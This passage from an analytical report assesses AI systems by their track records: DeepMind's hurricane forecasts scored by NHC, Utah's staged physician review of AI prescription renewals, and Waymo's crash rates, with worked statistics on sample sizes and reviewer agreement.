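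These tests got the model onto forecasters' screens for the 2025 season, but Norcross (2026) recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of the season nobody knew how much weight its forecasts deserved. Norcross, a hurricane specialist at FOX Weather, had a small role in designing the model's public display.

### How the National Hurricane Center scores a forecast

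Every six hours during a storm, NHC forecasters predict the position of its centre and the strength of its winds at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. After the season, analysts reconstruct each storm's history, called the best track. The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines track error as the distance between the forecast position and the best track, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Intensity error is the absolute difference between forecast and actual maximum wind, in knots. The best track involves some expert judgment, because analysts smooth out brief wobbles. It can differ by 5 to 10 miles from a position known precisely at the time, which matters little at a lead time of several days.

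NHC compares models only on the same set of forecasts, so a model can't score better by missing the difficult storms. It also accounts for runs that finish too late for forecasters to use. A run of the main US model that starts from noon data finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the official forecast is due. NHC therefore takes the latest run forecasters already had and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength.

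To allow for the difficulty of a season, NHC converts errors into skill, the percentage improvement over a baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baselines are simple statistical models that use a storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. In 2025 the official five-day intensity forecasts for the Atlantic were off by 20.4 knots on average, 50% more than over the previous five years. The baseline's error rose by 90%, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots. The official forecasts' skill relative to the baseline therefore improved from 32% to 46%, although their raw errors made the forecasters look worse.

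### The results for 2025

Cangialosi and colleagues give these average track errors, in nautical miles:

| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| NHC official | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| European Centre (physics) | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| US GFS (physics) | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
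| US HAFS-A (hurricane physics) | 107.1 | 180.2 | 85.4 | 163.1 |
| No-skill baseline | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
| Forecasts compared | 103 | 59 | 87 | 49 |

At three days in the Atlantic, the error of DeepMind's model was 18% smaller than that of the official NHC forecast, and its skill was 77%, against 72% for NHC and 56% for GFS. At five days it no longer beat the official forecast, and its error was only 1.4 nautical miles smaller than that of the European Centre's main physics model. The launch announcement had reported an advantage of 140 km (76 nautical miles), but it used the European ensemble and pooled two oceans, so the figures are not directly comparable. The gap is still a reason not to assume that a model's live forecasts will match its backtest. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model led clearly from two days onwards.

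The average intensity errors, in knots, were less flattering:

| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 14.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| NHC official | 14.6 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| European Centre (physics) | 29.6 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| US GFS (physics) | 25.8 | 32.2 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| US HAFS-A (hurricane physics) | 16.2 | 21.8 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
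| No-skill baseline | 31.0 | 37.3 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) says DeepMind's model beat the official Atlantic intensity forecast at most lead times. In NHC's final comparison, which scored both on the same cases, the model was better at three of the eight lead times, by less than a knot each time. In the eastern Pacific, the official intensity forecast was better at all eight. Matching NHC on Atlantic intensity was still remarkable for a model with a coarse global grid, because meteorologists had thought intensity forecasts needed fine detail of a storm's core.

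### How many independent forecasts a season contains

The 103 three-day forecasts in the Atlantic comparison provide much less information than forecasts of 103 separate storms would. If a model gets the winds steering a hurricane wrong in Monday morning's forecast, it will probably get them wrong in Monday afternoon's too.

Suppose that n forecasts of one storm have errors with the same variance, and that any two of the errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n times the variance of a single error. For independent forecasts it would be 1 ÷ n times. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

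effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 30 forecasts and r = 0.5, this is 30 ÷ 15.5, or about two. Further forecasts of the same storm hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 2 here.

The 2025 Atlantic season had 13 named storms and 240 official forecasts, about 18 per storm. At a correlation of r = 0.5, each storm's forecasts are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and the whole season's about 25. The 0.5 is only illustrative, and a correlation of 0.2 would give about 53 for the season and one of 0.8 about 16. DeepMind's sample was smaller because its forecasts were not yet available for the first two Atlantic storms. Its 103 three-day forecasts came from at most 11 storms and, at r = 0.5, were worth at most about 20 independent ones.

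With 20 shared questions, the formula for comparing two forecasters gives 2.80 × s ÷ √20, or 0.63s, as the smallest gap that can be reliably detected. Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two forecasters' errors. If s were 40 nautical miles, the gap would have to be at least 25. DeepMind's lead of 15 over the official three-day forecast is too small, but its lead of 62 over GFS would be large enough even if s were 80. On these assumptions, one Atlantic season could show that DeepMind's model was better than a weak rival such as GFS, but not that it was better than NHC's forecasters.

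A single storm can also distort a season's averages. GFS wrongly forecast that Melissa would turn away before reaching Jamaica, and Local 10 reports that the storm raised the model's Atlantic track errors by roughly 20–30% in forecasts four to seven days ahead. The UK Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* gives its own physics model a five-day Atlantic error of 471 km, against a five-year average of 386 km, and attributes the poor season mainly to Melissa. The same model did slightly better than its average in the north-east Pacific. Part of DeepMind's Atlantic lead over GFS therefore comes from GFS's large errors on one storm.

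### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

The best way to make up for a small sample is to test the model on a new season's storms. In preliminary figures up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model again had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the comparison, and its five-day error was as much as 30% below the official forecast's. The figures, reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026), come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. On intensity, DeepMind's forecasts only matched NHC's, and both were less accurate than those of HCCA, a blend of models that corrects for each one's past errors.

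Most of this evidence probably comes from the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports only 10 named storms and one hurricane in the Atlantic all year, while Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) reports 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind's five-day lead in 2025 also came from the Pacific, so the 30% may overstate what an Atlantic forecaster can expect.

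The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, struck near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. The physics-based models had favoured a weaker, slower storm hitting farther west. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model came closest to the landfall point and, three days ahead, predicted the time to within a few hours. The European and US physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least a day too late. But NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that the official forecast was more accurate on the storm's strength. Isaias is a clear example of the model's skill at forecasting tracks, but if forecasts of the same storm have a correlation of r = 0.5, all the forecasts of Isaias together provide no more evidence than two independent ones.

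The people scoring the model are not entirely independent of it. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's account of the model in *Nature*, lists Franklin and two of the four people who wrote NHC's verification report as co-authors. Another co-author, Wallace Hogsett, led NHC's adoption of AI models and then founded the company that analysed Isaias. The risk of bias is limited because NHC settled its scoring rules long before the model existed, and the forecasts that the model beat were NHC's own. NHC also publishes the error of each official forecast since 1970, and DeepMind offers an archive of its past predictions, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

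### Other oceans, sudden strengthening and new versions

NHC's scores cover the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, but DeepMind is also bringing the model to weather agencies in the Philippines, Taiwan, Indonesia and Vietnam. The evidence from other oceans is encouraging for track forecasts. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes FGN, the general weather model behind DeepMind's hurricane forecasts, and reports that it has about a day's advantage on tracks over GenCast, the company's previous model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested both models on 53 storms from 2025 and also found that FGN forecast tracks better, although the winds it predicted were too weak at short and intermediate lead times.

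Intensity is less certain. *TC-Next* (Wang, Chen and Luo, 2026) presents a rival method that estimates a storm's position and strength from satellite images and a model's general weather forecast. When applied to the DeepMind model's weather forecasts for the 2025 western Pacific season, the method had a smaller average intensity error than DeepMind's specialised storm tracker at every lead time tested, up to 24 hours. The result doesn't bear on forecasts several days ahead, but it gives an agency in Manila reason to score the forecasts itself.

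Good averages are also little evidence of skill at forecasting rapid intensification, a rise in maximum winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which can turn a weak storm into a major hurricane overnight. NHC counted 23 episodes in the Atlantic in 2025. If all of them came from the season's five hurricanes, they were equivalent to about eight independent cases, assuming a correlation of r = 0.5 between episodes in the same hurricane. NHC scores these forecasts by dividing correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) shows that NHC's own forecasters scored higher than every model in 2025, including DeepMind's. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter lead times.

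Hurricane Melissa was the model's most celebrated success of this kind. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026) reports that, five days in advance, the model gave an 80% chance that the storm would make landfall in Jamaica at Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale. One event cannot show whether such 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, then at NHC, warned against judging a new tool by one storm and mentioned other cases in which traditional models had done better.

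The model has also changed over the period its record covers. DeepMind updated the part that tracks storms mid-season, in September 2025, and for 2026 it raised the number of possible futures from 50 to as many as 1,000. An experimental successor, WeatherNext 3, was running by September 2026. The early 2025 scores therefore describe a somewhat different system, much like the scores of since-replaced language models in forecasting tournaments. However, the hurricane model kept its lead on tracks after the changes, and all the current versions performed almost equally well on Isaias.

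One AI model's good record is no guide to how well others perform. In 2025, the European Centre's AI model forecast hurricane tracks about as well as DeepMind's but had no skill at forecasting intensity. It was trained on coarse weather data that understates hurricanes' strength, whereas DeepMind had added measured storm strengths to its training data. Lowry reports that a correction the European Centre introduced in August 2026 cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. So far, the correction applies only to the model's single forecast, not to its ensemble.

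### How forecasters use the model now

Forecasters now give the model more weight because of its record, but people still write the official forecast. In 2025 the model was one experimental source among many. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* shows that by June 2026 it had joined the standard averages that forecasters consult, as one of six members for track and one of eight for intensity. These averages weight all members equally. HCCA, a combined forecast that weights its members by past performance, did not yet include DeepMind's model, though CIRA (2026), the Colorado State institute that works with NHC, reports that work to add it was under way.

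Giving DeepMind's model the same weight as each of the other five members of the track average is cautious. In 2025 the average, which did not yet include DeepMind, had a three-day Atlantic error of 98.8 nautical miles, about 1.5 times DeepMind's. If the other five members together keep that ratio and their errors are independent of DeepMind's, giving DeepMind one sixth of the weight produces a blend with errors about 26% larger than DeepMind's alone, and the best weight is about 69%. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is about 86%. One reason to give DeepMind less than these best weights is that the ratio of 1.5 comes from one season with at most 20 independent forecasts. Blending helps when models err in different ways, which is why Hogsett considers physics-based and AI models complementary.

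Forecasters can depart from any average, and they do so partly to keep the forecast steady. A model's forecast can change sharply from one run to the next, and officials deciding on an evacuation need to know whether a shift is real. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than NHC, but its early forecasts jumped far more. NHC accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts consistent. On the preliminary 2026 figures, forecasters who copied the model's track would have had smaller average errors, but they would have passed its jumps on to the public.

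Forecasters also don't know why the model is right. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes meteorologists uncomfortable. The model's track record can justify relying on it for the kinds of storms it has already forecast, but without an explanation, forecasters have little warning of which storm it will get wrong.

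## Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

A renewed prescription often has no clear outcome, unlike a hurricane forecast, which can be checked within days. If a patient faints three months after an AI system renewed her blood pressure tablets, the tablets may or may not be the cause, and the company behind the system may never hear about it. Utah's oversight of AI prescribing therefore relies mainly on expert judgment. Physicians check every decision at first, and fewer as the system's record grows.

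The first pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI system answers health questions online. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular rules so that companies can test AI products. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, lets the AI renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The AI may not start or change a treatment, or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

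A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, an electronic record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, then recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

### The three stages

The agreement reduces human review in three steps:

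1. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts of the stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a first stage of 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so that stage would cover more than 2,000 prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second stage in which the company checks only 10% of cases. If that applied to the 1,000 patients, physicians would review about 100 of them. The office's director can amend the plan in writing. The State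 of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists changes concerning drugs, health records, liability and outside validation, but none to the stages.

The agreement names measures for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach before moving to the next stage. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (April 2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in the first stage, but it also gives no number. The state will therefore decide whether an agreement rate is good enough after seeing it.

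Utah did set pass marks for Legion, another company that renews prescriptions with AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first mark allows at most four disagreements, so luck can easily change the result. An AI with a long-run agreement rate of 99% would fail about one time in nine, and one with a rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight.

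A third company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in October 2026 in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes its three stages of review. The last column of the table below applies the 3/n rule to all the cases that physicians review in full:

| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Later checks | Highest harm rate still plausible if no harm occurs |
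|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | 0.24% |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | 0.24% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample | 0.6% |

Nolla's shorter schedule is easier to justify by the lower stakes than by the difficulty of the task. An acne cream is less likely to cause serious harm than a heart drug, but Nolla's AI has to identify the condition and choose a treatment, whereas Doctronic's AI continues a treatment that a clinician chose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, also provides for state-vetted outside auditors and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm. Critics had complained that Doctronic's pilot lacked both protections.

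### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

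The AI escalated the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and judged 31% overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

If a rule had renewed every prescription without asking any questions, physicians would have agreed with it on about 74% of requests (91% of the 72, plus 31% of the 28), assuming they would have approved the cases in which they called the AI overly cautious. By selecting which prescriptions to renew, the AI raised agreement on renewals from 74% to 91%, but it also sent about 9% of all patients to a physician unnecessarily.

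Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The pilot was still in its first stage seven months after launch, so either fewer than 250 patients had gone through it or the state wanted more evidence before starting the next stage. If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended 180 renewals, and the 95% range for the first physicians' agreement rate is about 86% to 94%.

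That range would be wider if some of the cases were related. Matt Pavelle, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Three renewals for one person draw on the same medical history, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of renewals.

### When physicians disagree with each other

The second physicians saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Both physicians objected to 3% of all recommended renewals. If the second physicians had reviewed every recommended renewal and objected to 9%, as the first did, the share with at least one objection would have been 9 + 9 − 3 = 15%.

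On that assumption, the state could have reported the same performance as 97% (at least one physician agrees), 91% (the first physician agrees) or 85% (both agree). Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable blog post, gives only the 97% figure. The 91% figure is the fairest of the three for comparing the AI with a physician, because it uses one reviewer, with no second review if the first disagrees.

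Under the same assumption, two physicians would disagree on 12% of the renewals (15 − 3) and agree on 88%. This is consistent with the State of Utah's report, in its slides, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The AI could therefore be about as good as a typical reviewer, but the agreement rate would be much the same if the AI were better.

A rough model shows why. Let a be the probability that a physician judges a case correctly, and assume that physicians err independently and equally often in both directions. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

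a² + (1 − a)² = 0.88

The solution is a ≈ 0.94. A perfect AI, which recommended only appropriate renewals, would still have its reviewer's agreement only 94% of the time, because the reviewer would wrongly object to the other 6%. Now let w be the share of Doctronic's recommended renewals that were in fact inappropriate. Physicians object correctly to 94% of those and wrongly to 6% of the rest, and together these objections make up the observed 9%:

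0.94w + 0.06(1 − w) = 0.09

This gives w ≈ 3%. On these assumptions, roughly two thirds of the first physicians' objections were mistaken, and the AI was wrong about a third as often as the raw figure suggests. The inputs are rounded percentages from a small sample, so the 3% is only an illustration. The ceiling matters more, because an agreement rate well above 94% would indicate more lenient reviewers rather than a better AI.

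This problem also affects Legion's pass marks. If Legion's reviewers disagree with each other as often as Doctronic's, even a perfect AI would almost never reach 98% over 250 requests. Physicians may agree more often on Legion's cases, but if they don't, the AI can pass only when its reviewers defer to it.

### Who the reviewers are and what they see

The physicians whose reviews produced the published figures work for Doctronic. Their rate of agreement with the AI helps determine how soon the company can operate with less review, and every renewal they question takes up its time. This does not show that they were lenient, and they judged nearly a third of the escalations overly cautious, which would be unlikely if they were simply deferring to the AI. But Doctronic also has an interest in escalations being judged overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, its other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that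 the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response.

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the pilot early on because there was little information about the system's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation. Utah has since started an independent evaluation, and Mello now sits on the state's healthcare AI advisory group. Such an evaluation will be most informative if it includes renewals that Doctronic's physicians approved as well as those they questioned, and if reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's decision.

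Even independent reviewers could miss errors that come from incomplete information. The published agreement rate measures how often renewals looked appropriate given what the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a record of dispensed drugs can leave out: recent laboratory results, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention a new diagnosis, the AI and both physicians may all approve a renewal that the patient's own doctor would refuse. The rough model above does not account for these shared errors because it assumes that physicians err independently.

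The officials considered requiring access to each patient's health record, or a free video appointment for patients without a record. They decided against it, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and many of them might lose access to the service. Instead, they recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the appointment, and note why any patients decline. This keeps the service open to people who may need it most, but the gap in the evidence remains for everyone who declines.

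### What happens to patients afterwards

Outcomes could reveal errors that reviewers miss, but the pilot relies mostly on reports to collect them. Doctronic must tell the state about any complaint, and about any adverse health outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". The agreement provides for a yearly review of clinical outcomes in the third stage. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had notified the office of a serious safety incident. According to the page, most measures of benefit would come in later stages.

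If none of the first 250 patients had suffered serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or about one patient in 400. Both figures assume that someone notices and reports every serious harm. If only a share q of harms is reported, the limit for n patients becomes 3 ÷ (n × q). With one harm in ten reported, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4% even after 1,250 patients with no known harm.

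The first 250 patients also provide less evidence about the AI than their number suggests. A physician approves each of their renewals in advance and can stop a dangerous one, so a result without harm reflects both the AI and the physician. The AI first acts alone in the second stage, where 1,000 patients without harm would put the upper limit on the rate of harm at 0.3%. A pilot this size cannot rule out much rarer harms, which matter once a system serves millions of people.

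The pilot also could not show much about individual drugs. If 250 patients were spread evenly over about 190 drugs, each drug would have one or two cases. A drug that accounts for 1% of renewals would come up about 12 times among the first 1,250 patients, and 12 cases without harm would still be consistent with a harm rate of up to 22%. The most important safety changes so far have therefore come from clinical knowledge. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed in its May memorandum to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It also proposed that Doctronic screen patients for signs of bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and that a physician see these patients after about 90 days.

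The record also comes from ordinary, cooperative patients, so even a clean one is poor evidence about people who lie to obtain a drug. According to the status page, an outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and would stop the system from dispensing controlled substances.

The third stage is meant to catch problems that appear later, but its samples are small. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals a month, physicians would check between 50 and 100 of them. If a new fault affected 1% of renewals, a sample of 50 would have a 61% chance of missing it, and a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance. New faults are a realistic concern because Doctronic plans regular updates, and the agreement's patient counts do not restart when the software changes. Pavelle also hopes to add injectable drugs once the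 system has proved safe on the current list, but a record of renewing tablets would not show how well it handles injectables.

### The earlier study of urgent care

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care appointments held by video or phone. According to the company's proposal, which is part of the agreement, the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and also impressed Utah's commerce department.

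Urgent care and renewals require different judgments. An urgent-care clinician typically deals with a new complaint, such as a sore throat, and chooses a short course of treatment. A renewal requires judging whether a drug the patient has taken for months or years is still right, which may depend on a kidney test or a change in blood pressure. In the May memorandum, state officials described chronic disease as the area where a patient's long-term data matter most.

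The 99.2% agreement on treatment plans was also a lenient measure. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases, so treatment plans must often have counted as aligned when the diagnoses differed. That can be harmless, since rest and fluids suit many infections, but a high match on treatment can hide considerable disagreement about what is wrong with the patient.

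The pilot suggests that the urgent-care study's figure of 99.2% agreement across 500 cases transferred poorly. Agreement on recommended renewals was 91% in the pilot, and chance cannot explain the drop, because the 95% range for the urgent-care figure starts at about 98%. However, the two studies defined agreement differently, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The urgent-care study did give Utah reason to believe that the AI could take a coherent medical history. That was a fair argument for starting a trial in which physicians approved everything, but not for skipping that stage.

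### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, when a physician can adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who repeatedly renew without this review may spend months or years on treatment that no longer suits them.

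The state refused the next day. Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI's questions cover the points the board had raised, and that a physician was approving every renewal. They also pointed to Doctronic's monthly reports and the state's power to cancel the pilot, and invited the board to examine the agreement rates as they came in. The two sides later set up a joint working group.

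A physician had to approve every renewal in the first stage, which was a good reason not to suspend it. But the later stages remove that approval, so the board's main concern remains. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar objection to pilots in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In the later stages, the state relies on the AI to escalate the right cases and on the requirement that patients see a physician at regular intervals.

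The state's better argument is that the AI should be compared with ordinary renewals. In the May memorandum, officials observe that busy clinics often approve renewals in batches without looking closely at recent test results, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records. If ordinary renewals work this way, the careful reassessment the board describes is too high a standard for the AI. The officials concede that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an AI chat cannot replace a physical examination. Settling the question would mean comparing Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renew through their own doctors, with the same follow-up for both groups, but the agreement does not require this.

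## Driverless cars and the problem of rare failures

A driverless taxi makes many decisions on every trip, and nobody checks them individually. Its track record is the number of crashes per mile. Unlike the record of Utah's prescribing systems, this one rests mainly on outcomes. Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety page. That is more than enough to measure how often its cars are in crashes that injure someone, but barely enough to show anything about deaths, because US road crashes kill only about one person for every 90 million miles driven.

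### How many miles it takes to measure a death rate

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They first asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless fleet's rate was no higher.

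The answer comes from running the 3/n rule backwards. If F is the highest acceptable chance of a death in any one mile, the number of miles needed is:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F

With F at 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

Any death during the test raises the number of miles required. By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, one with two needs about 580 million, and one with ten needs about 1.6 billion.

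Showing that a car is better than human drivers usually takes far longer. If h is the human death rate and λ is the car's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − λ)]²

For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, the death rate λ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and the required distance n is about 11 billion miles. For one that is 5% safer, n is 215 billion miles. The required distance falls steeply as the difference in safety grows. The formula is unreliable when only a few deaths are expected, but a direct calculation shows that 580 million miles would usually be enough for a car with a death rate 80% below the human one.

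Less severe failures need much less driving, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if the car is 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

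The human death rate used as a benchmark for driverless cars also changes over time. *Driving to Safety* gives a US rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles for 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022. Against the 2022 rate, 224 million miles without a death would be enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers.

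These calculations ignore everything about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, reworks the problem and argues that developers have other grounds for confidence before launch, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on those grounds. Suppose a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice it. A run of 100 million miles without a death favours the safer possibility by a factor of about 8. It should raise an engineer's confidence in that possibility from 50% to 89%, or from 90% to 99%.

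### Waymo's results by severity

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives its totals through June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the ranges do not include uncertainty in the human figures.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
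|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically clear result. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would mean about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so even a record of no deaths would only just count as evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

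The company's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first comparison, which covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles.

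The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below human drivers' rate. With 64 crashes, the 95% range for the reduction is about 60% to 76%, which doesn't account for possible mistakes in the researchers' judgments. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

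Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims, in which other people seek compensation for damage or injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Liability claims depend on who was to blame, so they are less informative about crashes that other drivers cause.

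### Whether minor crashes predict fatal ones

Evidence on minor crashes accumulates faster because they are more common. At the human crash rates Waymo uses, a fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. For serious injuries, it would need about 14 million miles without such a crash.

Waymo's results have arrived roughly in order of severity, starting with the less severe events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, which was enough to detect moderate-to-large differences only in less severe events. At 22 million driverless miles, Waymo (2024) reported 84% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and the 2025 paper also examined serious injuries.

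Minor crashes provide the earliest evidence, but they are also the hardest to compare with human drivers' records. Waymo reports even slight contact, while human drivers report few such bumps. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour.

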